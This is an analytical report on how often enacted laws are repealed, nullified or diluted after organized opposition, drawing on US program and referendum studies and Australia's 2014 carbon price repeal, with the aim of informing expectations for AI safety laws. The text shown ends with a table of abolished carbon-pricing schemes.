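# How often enacted regulation is undone after organized opposition, and what this suggests for AI safety laws

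## What counts as undoing a law and how a repeal rate is measured

Australia abolished its carbon price in 2014. In 2017, the US Congress kept the health insurance mandate in law but reduced the penalty for ignoring it to zero.

People in both countries stopped owing anything under these rules, but only Australia repealed its rule, so a count of repealed statutes misses the American case.

Laws passed over strong opposition are often contested again after enactment, because the groups that lost can regroup and a new majority can take their side. How often the opponents win matters to anyone deciding whether a law is worth the effort of passing. AI safety laws are too new to have much of a record, so an estimate of their prospects has to rely on older laws in other fields, which forecasters call a reference class. Any rate taken from a reference class depends on which events count as undoing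 a law and which laws go into the denominator. Political scientists study the undoing of laws under names such as policy termination and policy dismantling. *Dismantling Public Policy* (Bauer, Jordan and colleagues, 2012) uses "dismantling" for anything from a reduction to a complete removal, which is sensible for a field of research but far too broad for calculating a percentage.

### Six outcomes, in order of severity

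| Outcome | What happens | Counts as a reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Full repeal | The legislature strikes the law from the books and puts nothing comparable in its place | Yes |
| Repeal and replacement | The legislature strikes the law and enacts a different, usually narrower, one | Yes |
| Nullification | The text stays, but its working part no longer operates | Yes |
| Preemption | A higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing a rule | Yes, where it displaces an enacted rule |
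| Dilution | An amendment keeps the law in force but narrows its scope or weakens its duties | No, counted separately |
| Delay | Lawmakers postpone the date on which the law's duties begin to apply | No, counted separately |

The Australian case is at the severe end, since the Parliament of Australia's *Clean Energy Legislation (Carbon Tax Repeal) Bill 2014* (2014) repealed the six Acts that had established carbon pricing. The American amendment to the health insurance mandate, reproduced in *Individual mandate* (2018), is a few lines long and replaces "2.5 percent" with "Zero percent" and "$695" with "$0". The Congressional Research Service's *The Individual Mandate for Health Insurance Coverage* (2020) explains that the requirement to hold insurance and the rules for calculating the penalty remain in statute. In *California v. Texas*, the US Supreme Court said that Congress "effectively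 nullified the penalty". Nullification is the right word for any case in which a law's text stays but nothing happens to those who ignore it, including when the law's enforcer has lost its whole budget.

The ranking is rough, since a postponement of several years can weaken a law more than a small amendment does. A nullified law is also easier to revive than a repealed one because a later legislature only has to restore the original number. Replacement needs the most care to classify. When one framework directive replaces six older ones, there are five fewer laws, but the duties may be as strict as before. The only way to tell whether any duties were removed is to compare the old and new texts.

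### One history, several rates

The repeal rate for the two laws in the opening sentences depends on the definition of undoing and the unit counted. If only full repeal counts, one of the two was undone. If nullification also counts, both were. But if the unit is the whole Affordable Care Act (the 2010 health law that contained the mandate), the count is again one of two, because the Act is still in force. In the Niskanen Center interview *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik says the Act survived, but Congress removed several of the cost controls that its designers had thought most important.

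*Does the European Union have a reverse gear?* (Gravey and Jordan, 2016) follows 19 environmental directives and regulations that member states or the European Commission openly listed for cutting between 1992 and 2014. Lawmakers reformed these laws 47 times. Gravey and Jordan compared each version with the one before it and coded whether the number of provisions, their scope and their strictness had been expanded, left unchanged or cut. They did this once for the legislation as a whole and once for its "instruments", meaning the separate standards, reporting duties and similar provisions inside each law.

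Sixteen of the 19 laws, or 84%, had been cut on at least one of the six measures. Ten had lost an instrument, nine had had one narrowed and eight had had one weakened. But most instruments stayed in place from one version to the next, and many were new. Cuts made up only 12% when Gravey and Jordan counted changes in the number of instruments and included the unchanged ones.

So 84% and 12% both accurately describe the same reforms, but the first figure groups very different laws together. The 2006 version of the Bathing Water Directive dropped 26 instruments and added 10, while the rules on shipping waste lost four and gained 30 between 1984 and 2006; both are among the 16. Neither figure is a rate of reversal as the table above defines it. Nearly all of these cuts are dilution, and the sample could not have produced a rate of full repeal because it included only laws with a later version.

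### From a yearly risk to a cumulative one

A repeal rate also needs a time period, because undoing 10 per cent of laws within two years is much faster than undoing 10 per cent within fifty. The usual solution is the hazard rate, h, which is the chance that a law still standing at the start of a year is undone during that year. If 10 of 100 laws are undone in the first year, the second year's hazard rate is the share of the remaining 90 that are undone in that year.

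Suppose h is the same every year. A law then survives one year with probability 1 − h, two years with probability (1 − h)², and T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The chance that it has fallen by then is the remainder:

P(undone by year T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Counting major alteration as well as outright termination can more than triple the estimated chance that a law is undone within ten years. For young US federal programs, Patashnik reports rates from *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) of about 1% a year for termination alone and 4 to 5% when major alteration is included. At 1% a year, the ten-year chance is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. At 4.5% a year, it is 1 − 0.955^10, or about 37%. Adding the yearly rates would give 45%, which is too high because it counts some laws as undone more than once.

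The formula can also convert a cumulative share into an annual rate. If 20% of some class of laws has been undone after 20 years, the constant hazard that would produce this is 1 − 0.8^(1/20), or about 1.1% a year, which can be compared with the annual rate from a study with a ten-year window.

Yearly rates also account for how long each law has been observed. A law passed three years ago could still be undone within its first ten, so counting it as a ten-year survivor would make laws look more durable than they are. Survival analysis, which epidemiologists use to study how long patients live after a treatment, counts each law only for the years in which its undoing could have been observed. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) applied this method to major repeals by the US Congress between 1877 and 2012 in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking*.

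A constant hazard is only a first approximation. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) describes three accounts of how the hazard changes over time for government agencies. In an older tradition, an agency is most at risk when it is new and grows safer as it builds ties with the groups it serves. Theories of deliberate design imply the reverse, because the coalition that created the agency is strongest on the first day and then slowly dissolves. Carpenter and Lewis argue that the hazard rises and then falls. Closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have learned something about how it performs, and the events they learn from, such as scandals and visible failures, are rare. In their data on US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, the hazard peaks about five years after creation. Laws differ from agencies, partly because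 a law cannot perform a task badly in quite the way an agency can, but the finding is a good reason to doubt that the hazard for laws is constant.

How the hazard changes as a law ages matters in practice. If a law has a hazard of 3% a year in its first decade and 0.5% a year in its second, its chance of being undone within 20 years is about 30%. A constant hazard of about 1.8% a year would give the same 20-year total, but it would understate the risk to a young law, putting the first-decade risk at 16% instead of 26%.

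Some of the decline with age may also occur because fragile laws tend to be repealed earlier, leaving a larger share of sturdy ones. If a group starts with equal numbers of fragile laws (5% annual risk of repeal) and sturdy ones (0.5%), the average risk among the surviving laws falls from 2.75% to about 1.8% after 20 years, even though no individual law has become safer.

Ragusa and Birkhead found that repeals come in spikes, above all when a party takes power after a long time in the minority and its members agree with one another. Laws of quite different ages can therefore be repealed within the same few years. A yearly average taken over a century will overstate the risk of repeal in most years and badly understate it in a few, and a hundred laws observed in one quiet decade provide less information than a sample of that size normally would.

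### Two denominators

A rate can have all enacted laws of some kind as its base, or only those that met a repeal drive, meaning an organized, sustained campaign to undo the law after enactment, whether or not it succeeds. With all laws as the base the result is an unconditional repeal rate. With only the contested laws it is a conditional one. An identity joins them:

P(reversal) = P(drive) × P(reversal given a drive) + P(no drive) × P(reversal given none)

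All the terms must cover the same period. The last term is seldom zero, because legislatures also repeal laws that nobody is campaigning against. For instance, Ragusa and Birkhead note that Congress often repeals wartime statutes soon after the war ends.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two rates can be. If 20% of laws meet a repeal drive within ten years, 40% of those drives succeed, and 2% of uncontested laws are repealed anyway, the unconditional rate is 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 9.6%. If instead 80% of laws meet a drive but only 11.5% of the drives succeed, with the 2% unchanged, the unconditional rate is again 9.6%. A contested law is more than three times as likely to be repealed in the first case as in the second, but someone who knows only the unconditional rate cannot tell which case applies.

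The unconditional rate sets an upper limit on the conditional rate, which cannot exceed P(reversal) divided by P(drive). With a 9.6% overall rate and drives against a fifth of all laws, drives succeed at most 48% of the time. For a law whose opponents are already organized on the day it passes, P(drive) is close to one, so the law's chance of reversal is close to the conditional rate. The conditional rate is much harder to measure than the unconditional rate because nobody keeps a register of campaigns.

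Gravey and Jordan provide partial evidence on both. Of their 47 reforms, 29 followed an open call for cuts and 18 did not. Cuts were the least common direction of change even after such calls, and they were rarer still in the other 18 reforms, at 6% of the changes in instrument numbers. Political pressure may explain the difference, but all 19 laws were targeted at some point, so the comparison includes no law that was never targeted. Campaigners also choose their targets. If they choose laws they expect to defeat, the conditional rate reflects the weakness of those laws as well as the strength of the campaign.

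### Choosing cases without looking at the outcome

Anyone who estimates from memory how often repeal drives succeed will start with the famous cases, and a drive usually becomes famous by winning. Suppose opponents mount 50 drives and win 10, and historians remember eight of the wins and four of the 40 defeats. Even if they remember each of those cases accurately, the success rate among them is eight in twelve, or 67%, while the true rate is 20%.

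No government publication lists the repeals that Congress has made, so Ragusa and Birkhead had to assemble their list from historical newspapers and reference books. Such a list can show when major repeals happen, but it is a poor guide to how many attempts failed.

People relying on memory can also underestimate how often laws are repealed. Patashnik traces the old saying that government programs are immortal to the fact that people still see the surviving programs, such as Social Security and the interstate highways, but not the ones that ended. Someone who reasons from surviving programs will put the repeal rate near zero, while reasoning from celebrated repeals will put it above one half. Both samples are selected on the outcome, meaning that whether a law was repealed affected whether it was included.

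Researchers can leave out failed attempts to undo a law without meaning to. Gravey and Jordan included only laws that lawmakers had reopened at least once after opponents targeted them, because they needed two versions to compare. That was reasonable for finding out whether dismantling happens in the EU at all, and they say the sample need not represent EU law as a whole. But it excludes laws that opponents attacked and never managed to reopen, so the 84% does not estimate how often an attack on a law succeeds.

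The remedy is to select policies by a rule that ignores what happened to them later. *How long do policy changes matter?*, the economist Zach Groff's summary of his own study, describes a strict version. From a subset of US states, he took every referendum since 1900 that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, and only then traced whether each policy was in force in later decades.

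The following sections use a simpler version of the same approach. Where possible, they count every enacted rule of one kind, such as every carbon price or every state law imposing a particular duty, and then how many of those were undone. Where no complete list exists, a well-documented case can still show how a reversal came about, but it can't establish how often reversals happen.

The boundary of the "kind" also has to be fixed in advance, but a narrow class can mislead even when it is chosen before anyone has seen the results. Lewis (2002) argues in *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality* that a well-known earlier study of US agencies may have understated how often agencies in general are terminated, because it looked only at those inside cabinet departments.

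Complete classes are often small. If a class holds ten laws and all ten are still standing, the observed reversal rate is zero, but a true rate as high as 26% would still produce that result one time in twenty. This calculation also assumes that the ten outcomes are independent, which is hardly the case when the laws face the same opponents in the same political season.

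## How often laws are undone in large samples

One large study tracks how US federal programs end, though programs are smaller units than laws. Berry and colleagues followed every domestic program the federal government set up between 1971 and 2003 and recorded terminations separately from restructurings. They found that both were common, contrary to the old saying that government programs never end.

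Eric Patashnik reports yearly rates from the study of about 1% for termination and 4 to 5% for termination or major alteration. These rates apply to young programs. If they held for 20 years, about 18% of programs would end, and about 60% would end or undergo major alteration, assuming a combined rate of 4.5% a year. Both totals may be too high, because the risk could fall as programs age.

Restructuring a program doesn't necessarily reverse it, because the restructured program may go on paying the same people under a new name. The termination rate alone is therefore the better comparison for the repeal of a law, although it probably misses some programs that survived only on paper. Berry and colleagues also observed significant changes in programs' funding, and a program that has lost most of its money is close to nullified even if it isn't counted as terminated.

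Programs were most at risk when the partisan make-up of Congress differed substantially from what it was when they were created. The risk rises as the party that held the majority at enactment loses seats.

The main weakness of this sample as evidence about regulation is that its programs come from the government's catalogue of domestic assistance, which contains few regulations. An assistance program has beneficiaries who notice when it ends. A regulation often imposes costs on organized firms and spreads its benefits over people who may not know it exists, which should make it easier to undo. But many assistance programs need new money from Congress every year, so opponents can end them by blocking it, whereas a legal duty stays in force until opponents assemble a majority against it. Data on assistance programs cannot show which of these differences matters more.

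### Agencies that die and duties that outlive them

Scholars of bureaucracy once thought government agencies were nearly immortal too. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* partly supported the idea, but he wrote it before statisticians had good methods for estimating the risk of termination over time. David Lewis later found that postwar agencies were terminated more often than scholars had realized, and that termination became more likely after political turnover. Some agencies designed to be insulated from political control lasted longer.

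However, Carpenter and Lewis describe two cases that show why the death of an agency is a poor proxy for the repeal of a law. In 1989, after a crisis among the savings and loan institutions that the Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated, Congress abolished the Board and divided its regulatory work among a new Office of Thrift Supervision, a new housing finance board and a reorganized deposit insurer. The Board counts as a dead agency, but the lenders still had a regulator. When Republicans tried to eliminate the Department of Energy in the 1990s, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that the great majority of its programs would have to continue elsewhere.

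Some agencies disappear without a successor. In 1995 a new Republican majority eliminated the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology. Many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects such as health care. But the office didn't regulate anyone, so eliminating it didn't free any firm from a legal duty.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that politicians terminate fewer agencies when deficits are high, even though politicians nearly always defend closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money in the short run, including severance pay for its staff and spending to win over legislators who would otherwise defend it. A government short of cash may therefore have to put off a closure that would save money later.

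### Landmark laws and the ten-year peak

Jordan Ragusa used the legal database Westlaw to record each formal repeal of a provision in landmark US laws enacted from 1951 to 2006, which he took from a list compiled by the political scientist David Mayhew. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), he writes that the risk of repeal rises for about five two-year Congresses and then declines for the rest of a law's life. The risk therefore peaks about ten years after enactment, roughly twice as late as it does for agencies.

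Ragusa counted a repeal when Congress had struck even one provision of the original law. Most of these repeals would count as dilution under the definitions in the table of outcomes above, and some would be housekeeping. He chose this measure because he wanted to explain when a later majority decides to undo its predecessors' work, and he thought counting the provisions struck raised conceptual problems of its own.

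His forecast for the Affordable Care Act shows how much this definition matters. In the year the Act passed, he guessed from its page count that it had 1,300 provisions. He put the chance of some repeal during the next Congress at 52% if Republicans won only the House and 59% if they won both chambers. If they then also won the presidency, he put the chance in the following Congress at 69%. He still thought repeal of the whole Act was unlikely and attributed the high percentages largely to the Act's length.

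A simplified calculation illustrates Ragusa's point about length. If 1,300 provisions each faced the same independent risk of repeal, a 52% chance of losing at least one would require a risk of only 0.06% per provision. A law with 50 such provisions would have less than a 3% chance of losing one. Ragusa's model does not work this way, and provisions of the same law are not repealed independently, but the example shows that a long law can have a high chance of "some repeal" while almost all of it is safe.

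His estimates of how party control changes the risk are more useful than the percentages. Divided government lowered the hazard by 25%, and the enacting party's continued control of at least one chamber lowered it by 20%. Laws passed under divided government were also more durable, although he could see this only when he observed them for long enough.

Ragusa's account does not give the total share of landmark laws repealed, so readers cannot calculate a ten-year or twenty-year repeal rate from it. Even if it did, counting a law as repealed when it loses a single provision would greatly overstate how often Congress undoes a law.

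### Repeals come in bunches

Using a stricter count, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major statutory repeals between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 in each two-year Congress. For example, Congress repealed tax laws in the 1920s, the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s, and several New Deal statutes in the 1990s, when those statutes were about sixty years old. Laws can therefore still be repealed long after their riskiest decade.

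To turn 1.3 repeals per Congress into a rate, we would need to know how many major laws were available to repeal. If Congress passed ten major laws in each two-year term, a number chosen only for illustration, 1.3 repeals per term would suggest that roughly 13% of major laws are eventually repealed. The true figure could be well above or below that, because it depends on how many laws count as major and on whether the repealed laws would have met the same standard when they passed.

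The average also hides the spikes in the series. These occur when a majority is united and has long been out of power, and each condition strengthens the effect of the other. In LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, Ragusa gives the example of 1995, when Republicans controlled both chambers for the first time in decades. The model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity raises the probability of repeal by 208% for a majority in that position, but has no effect for a party that has controlled both chambers throughout the previous ten years.

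An increase of 208% roughly triples the risk, but the result can still be small, since a 1% risk would become about 3%. Still, two laws of the same age and kind can face quite different risks if, for one of them, a party is about to return to power after a long absence. Tax laws were among the most likely to be undone in any period.

### Three large repeal drives

None of the researchers behind these figures separated laws that faced an organized campaign from laws that had been forgotten. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) does provide a small sample of campaigns, the major repeal drives since 1900. It identifies them using a count of *New York Times* articles between 1877 and 2017 that contain both "Congress" and "repeal", taken from Ragusa and Birkhead's later book, *Congress in Reverse*.

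Five spikes after 1900, each lasting six months or longer, are more than twice as high as any other. One concerns the Neutrality Act in 1939, which Mayhew and Yan set aside as foreign policy. The other four come from three domestic repeal drives in more than a century. Two concern Prohibition, the constitutional ban on alcohol; one concerns the Taft–Hartley Act, a 1947 law that restricted labour unions; and one concerns the Affordable Care Act.

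Only the drive against Prohibition achieved full repeal, which took 14 years from ratification in 1919 to the Twenty-First Amendment in 1933. Opponents of Taft–Hartley failed to repeal the whole Act in 1949 and then concentrated on section 14b, which allows states to pass "right-to-work" laws that unions oppose. They have not repealed that section either, even though the Democratic Party called for repeal of all or part of the Act in nine platforms between 1948 and 1980. The drive against the Affordable Care Act failed in Congress in 2017, although the nullified insurance mandate would be a partial win if counted separately.

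One success in three drives is a conditional repeal rate. Choosing cases by newspaper attention is much better than choosing them from memory, and it also picked up the two drives that failed. But success can add to the coverage, as in 1932 and 1933, when the spike includes articles about the repeal of Prohibition as it happened. The sample is also so small that, even if the three cases are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

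Mayhew and Yan found several dozen other calls for repeal in major-party platforms since 1900. Most are now forgotten, and none led to a comparably prominent campaign. A party's promise to repeal a law is therefore weak evidence that a major campaign will follow.

### Policies that barely passed

Repeal rates measure what happens to laws that pass, but not whether the same policy would have been adopted anyway if the law had failed. Zach Groff (who also writes as Zach Freitas-Groff) addresses both questions in a study of close referendums, with a sample of more than 800 state policies. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* reproduces the abstract of the paper, which he wrote as a doctoral student at Stanford.

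His method is called a regression discontinuity design. If two referendums each need 50% of the vote, and one gets 50.4% while the other gets 49.6%, bad weather on polling day could have reversed either result. Across enough such referendums, the policies that barely passed should resemble those that barely failed in popularity, cost and the strength of their opponents, so a difference in how many are in force decades later can be attributed to the vote. Comparing all winners with all losers would not work, because winning policies tend to be more popular and would have been more likely to pass at a later attempt had they lost.

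After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in place by more than 40 percentage points at 20, 40 and 100 years. This gap is the policy's counterfactual persistence. According to IRiSS, Stanford's social science institute, Freitas-Groff found the same general result in much smaller samples of international referendums and congressional legislation, which covered shorter periods.

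The figure for policies that passed is the one to compare with a repeal rate. Slightly more than a fifth of these policies were gone after a century, which is equivalent to losing about 0.2% of the remaining policies each year. At that rate, about 4% would be gone after 20 years. Repeals probably came faster at first, since the measured effect of passing fell faster in the early decades. The share gone at 20 years should therefore be between about 4% and a little over 20%, assuming that few repealed policies came back later.

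This rate is low, and two features of the data affect it in opposite ways. Freitas-Groff asked whether a policy "or a version of it" was in place, so a law that opponents had diluted could count as a survivor, which would lower the rate. Legislators removed some of the missing policies only because they had become obsolete, which raises it. When he excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, the effect of passing grew.

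The gap between winning and losing proposals narrowed mainly because many of the losing ones passed in the first years or decades after their defeat. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that supporters of local land conservation measures also returned to the ballot. Municipalities where a measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums.

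Freitas-Groff attributes persistence to people no longer paying attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then falls back towards normal, whichever side won. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after seeing a policy in operation, or that having a policy in place increased support for it over time. This challenges theories of policy feedback, in which a law in force creates groups with a stake in keeping it.

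He also found that policies persisted less if they affected more people directly or had received more news coverage before the election season, as we would expect if inattention protects policies. The difference was modest, but it matters for laws with organized opponents, who try to keep attention on the law after others lose interest. The 80% survival figure still covers policies whether or not anyone kept fighting them, because a narrow vote shows only that many people opposed a policy at the time.

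### How long a victory lasts

Freitas-Groff also argues that organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, underestimate how long policy victories last. He reports that when these organizations fund policy campaigns, they typically assume a victory brings about five years of benefit. He estimates that the effect of passing takes about 50 years to halve and that a narrow win adds at least 100 years in force on average, so he considers the usual assumption too low by more than a factor of ten.

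Part of the 100-year estimate depends on extrapolation. If the effect starts at 100 points, falls to 50 by year 50 and is 40 in year 100, a narrow win adds between 45 and 75 years in force during the first century. The rest must come from later years, for which there are few data or none. But even 45 years is nine times the usual assumption, so his main criticism does not depend on those later years.

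Analysts may have chosen a short period to account for other problems, such as a policy becoming less useful or a substitute appearing. If so, using a longer period without lowering the assumed yearly benefit would overstate a campaign's value. Freitas-Groff accepts that the period and the yearly benefit are linked. He could see a case for using 50 to 100 years instead of the roughly 150 that his results might suggest, but he still considers five to ten years far too low.

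He also tested whether policies last because they are too trivial for anyone to bother repealing. He rated each policy's importance on a five-point scale and used official forecasts of its effect on public finances, and neither measure predicted persistence. The rating was subjective, though, and he had too few policies in any one field to say whether pollution rules, for instance, differ from the rest.

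Results from very close votes may not apply to policies that win comfortably, since a popular policy that fails the first time has a better chance of passing later. In a simulation in a later version of the paper, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after 100 years for initiatives with more than 55% support. Results from states that require a supermajority were broadly similar to the main ones, with slightly fewer repeals, but those estimates were imprecise.

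The most serious limitation for regulation is that Freitas-Groff's headline figure may overstate the counterfactual persistence of regulatory laws, because legislators can easily adjust a numerical threshold or a schedule of fines by degrees. He saw signs that failed tax proposals and failed bills in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. For policies that can be adjusted this way, winning the first vote may have little lasting effect on whether *some* version is in force, though it could still affect how strict that version is.

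He also cites research that found US executive orders were repealed even less often. That research cannot show persistence in his sense, because another president might have issued the same order if the first had not.

### The rates side by side

The low rate for referendum policies is hard to reconcile with the 1% a year that Patashnik reports for young federal programs, if both rates are constant over time. At 1% a year, 63% of programs would end within a century, about three times the loss that Freitas-Groff observed. Part of the difference may arise because the risk falls with age, as Carpenter and Lewis found for agencies after about the fifth year. Freitas-Groff's broader definition of survival probably explains some of it too, and state referendum policies may be more durable than federal assistance programs.

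The referendum figures imply that roughly 2 to 20% of policies are ended completely within ten years and 4 to 20% within twenty. Patashnik's rate of 1% a year for federal programs would mean about 10% end within ten years and 18% within twenty, inside both ranges. In the table, "calculated" marks figures derived by arithmetic, and the rows for federal programs assume that the yearly rates he reports stay constant.

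| Study and sample | What counts as an ending | Within ten years | Within twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal programs, at the yearly rate Patashnik reports | Termination | About 10% (calculated) | About 18% (calculated) |
| Federal programs, at the yearly rates Patashnik reports | Termination or major alteration | 34–40% (calculated) | 56–64% (calculated) |
| Freitas-Groff: state policies that narrowly passed | No version in place | About 2% to just over 20% (calculated) | About 4% to just over 20% (calculated) |
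| Carpenter and Lewis: federal agencies | Termination of the agency | No total; risk peaks at about year five | No total |
| LegBranch: Ragusa's landmark laws | Repeal of at least one provision | No total; risk peaks at about year ten | No total |
| Ragusa and Birkhead: major repeals | Major statutory repeal | No rate; 1.3 repeals per Congress | No rate |
| Mayhew and Yan: major domestic repeal drives | Full repeal | 0 of 3 (calculated) | 1 of 3 so far; the Affordable Care Act dates from 2010 (calculated) |

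## Carbon pricing: Australia's repeal and the schemes that survived

By 2026, governments had put 100 carbon prices into force and abolished 13 of them. A carbon price makes emitters pay for each tonne of greenhouse gas they release. Some governments charge it as a tax, while others use an emissions trading system, in which firms must hand over a permit for every tonne and can trade permits. Unlike most federal assistance programs, carbon prices impose costs on organized industries. The World Bank's list of carbon prices includes the abolished ones, so we can use it to calculate a reversal rate for a whole class of regulation.

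Australia passed, ran and repealed its carbon price in less than three years, and official records cover almost every step.

### How Australia adopted a carbon price

Kevin Rudd's Labor government first proposed an emissions trading system in 2009. The Senate rejected it that August by 42 votes to 30, according to the Parliament of Australia's chronology, *Australian climate change policy to 2015*. The Liberal opposition leader, Malcolm Turnbull, reportedly then agreed to support an amended version. On 1 December his party replaced him with Tony Abbott, and the next day the Senate rejected the scheme again. Rudd postponed it in April 2010.

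His successor, Julia Gillard, revived the idea after the 2010 election left Labor without a majority. In return for their support, the Greens required a committee of parliamentarians who accepted that Australia needed a carbon price. The government's plan became the Clean Energy Act 2011, the main law in a package of 18 bills. The Senate passed it on 8 November 2011 by 36 votes to 32, as *Australia passes controversial carbon pollution tax* (2011) reported.

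The carbon price took effect on 1 July 2012 at A$23 a tonne. O'Gorman and Jotzo (2014) explain in *Impact of the carbon price on Australia's electricity demand, supply and emissions* that it applied to 348 power stations, mines, factories and other large emitters, which together produced over 60% of national emissions. The price was to rise to A$24.15 in the second year and A$25.40 in the third, and the market would set it from July 2015. About half of the expected revenue went to low- and middle-income households through tax cuts and higher welfare payments. Industries that competed with foreign producers received some free permits.

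Australians came to call the scheme a "carbon tax" because the government fixed the price for three years. The fixed price also became a liability. St John and Swoboda (2014) note in *Bills Digest no. 3 2014–15*, a briefing for members of parliament, that planners had expected a market price of A$29 in 2015–16. But by mid-2014, permits in the European Union's trading system cost about A$8.70, and Australian firms were due to gain access to them in 2015. If the scheme had not been repealed and European prices had stayed low, the Australian price would probably have fallen sharply within a year.

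Rudd, who had returned as Labor prime minister in June 2013, announced that July that he would switch to a market price a year early, citing the cost of living. He lost office before he could do it.

### The repeal campaign and the new Senate

The Liberal–National Coalition promised repeal from the beginning, and Abbott called his promise a "pledge in blood" (Owens, 2014, *Carbon tax repealed by Senate at the third attempt*). When the price took effect, a substantial share of experts, including some in industry, did not expect it to survive. O'Gorman and Jotzo think this uncertainty probably limited the price's effect on investment in power plants. A company that expects a carbon price to disappear has little reason to build a plant that only pays off if the price stays. The threat of repeal may therefore have reduced the number of investors who would later have wanted to defend the scheme.

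Opponents of the carbon price could point to rising electricity bills. Household power prices rose by 25% in the two years after carbon pricing began, and O'Gorman and Jotzo attribute 10 percentage points of that to the policy. But prices had already risen by 54% in the previous four years. In slides on New South Wales, Jotzo attributes 44 points of an 81% increase between 2008–09 and 2012–13 to network costs and 10 to carbon costs. Most of the increase therefore had other causes, but it was easy to blame the new charge for all of it.

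Many businesses told a Senate inquiry that the carbon price had seriously affected their costs, and several groups said it made Australia less competitive. Industry generally supported repeal in principle, but its support was limited because the government had not finished designing a replacement and some business groups disliked the uncertainty.

The Coalition won the September 2013 election and introduced 11 repeal bills in November. The House of Representatives passed them within eight days. But the senators elected in 2013 did not take their seats until July 2014, and Labor and the Greens had enough votes in the old Senate to block repeal. They defeated the last of the bills in March 2014.

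In the new Senate, the Coalition had 33 seats and needed 39 votes. With Labor and the Greens opposed, it had to win over six of the eight remaining senators. Three of those belonged to the Palmer United Party, led by the businessman Clive Palmer. He supported repeal but wanted energy companies to pass all their savings on to customers. He also refused to support abolishing two bodies that the original package had created, the Clean Energy Finance Corporation and the Climate Change Authority.

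The new Senate rejected the main bills on 10 July, after Palmer changed his position. The government then accepted his party's amendment requiring savings to be passed on. On 17 July the Senate voted 39 to 32 for repeal, as InDaily's *Carbon tax abolished by Parliament* (2014) reported, and the repeal took effect retrospectively from 1 July. The law was repealed 32 months after it passed, and the price had applied for exactly two years.

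### What Australia lost and what it kept

Only eight of the original 11 repeal bills passed that July. The other three would have abolished the finance corporation and the Climate Change Authority, and cancelled income tax cuts planned for 2015. The corporation, which had A$10 billion to invest in clean energy, had many defenders, partly because it made a profit. But Palmer's refusal was enough to save it, because the government could not reach 39 votes without his senators. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency, which funds new technology, also survived, although the main repeal bill cut its budget.

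The new government closed the Climate Commission, a body that informed the public about climate science, in September 2013 without waiting for Parliament. It needed a Senate majority to abolish the finance corporation and the authority because they were established by Acts of Parliament. Supporters of the commission raised A$900,000 in donations and continued the commission's work as a private organization, the Climate Council.

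The repeal also ended a large source of public revenue. Australia emitted about 578 million tonnes in 2011–12. If the scheme covered 60% of that, permits for a full year at A$25.40 a tonne would have been worth nearly A$9 billion. Actual revenue would have been lower because some industries received free permits.

The effect on emissions is harder to measure. In the market that serves most of the country's electricity users, emissions were 8.2% (29 million tonnes) lower during the two years of the carbon price than in the two years before. O'Gorman and Jotzo attribute 11 to 17 million tonnes of that reduction (roughly 40 to 60%) to the price. They estimated this by calculating how much customers cut their electricity use and how far generators shifted away from coal.

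The consultancy Frontier Economics (2014) emphasized other causes. A flooded mine had shut down significant brown-coal generation in Victoria just before the price began, and electricity demand had been falling for three years. Hydroelectric companies had also postponed generation until the carbon price let them earn more. That was a response to the price, but it shifted emissions between years without reducing the total.

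Emissions rose slightly after the repeal. Power plants emitted about 1.5 million tonnes more in the year to September 2014 than in the year to June, according to the Sydney Morning Herald's *Emissions slide began to reverse after the end of the carbon price* (2015). They had cut emissions by 7.5 million tonnes in the final year of the price. Some of the early increase came from unusually weak winds and lower hydroelectric output, according to RenewEconomy's *Electricity emissions jump as carbon price dumped, coal rebounds*. Short-term changes were likely to be small because large reductions in electricity emissions depend on new power plants, and few companies build one in response to a price that lasts two years.

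Australia later returned to carbon pricing on a smaller scale. In 2014 the Coalition planned to spend A$1.15 billion over four years paying companies to cut emissions instead of charging them. It also planned a "safeguard mechanism" to stop large emitters from exceeding their past levels. The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* now lists the Safeguard Mechanism as a trading system that started in 2023. Its price of A$36 a tonne is higher than both the original scheme's A$23 and the A$25.40 planned for that scheme's third year, but it covers 26% of national emissions, compared with more than 60% under the original.

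Whether the 2011 policy survived therefore depends on when someone checks. In 2020, Australia had no carbon price that met the World Bank's definition. In 2026, the policy might have counted as surviving under Freitas-Groff's broader definition. Under this report's definitions, the repeal still counts as a reversal because emitters went nine years without the charge.

### How many carbon prices governments have abolished

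The World Bank counts a scheme as implemented once it has a basis in law and emitters face enforceable obligations, and as abolished if it once met that standard but is no longer in place. Its *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) puts the number in force at 87, seven more than a year earlier. The 13 abolished schemes bring the total to 100. The table breaks down all 100 using the dashboard entries.

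| Group | Ever implemented | Abolished | Share abolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schemes | 100 | 13 | 13% |
| Canada, federal and provincial | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| Rest of the world | 81 | 2 | 2% |
| Carbon taxes | 55 | 8 | 15% |
| Trading systems | 45 | 5 | 11% |
| National schemes | 52 | 2 | 4% |
| State, provincial and city schemes | 47 | 11 | 23% |
| Schemes that started by 2016 | 41 | 3 | 7% |

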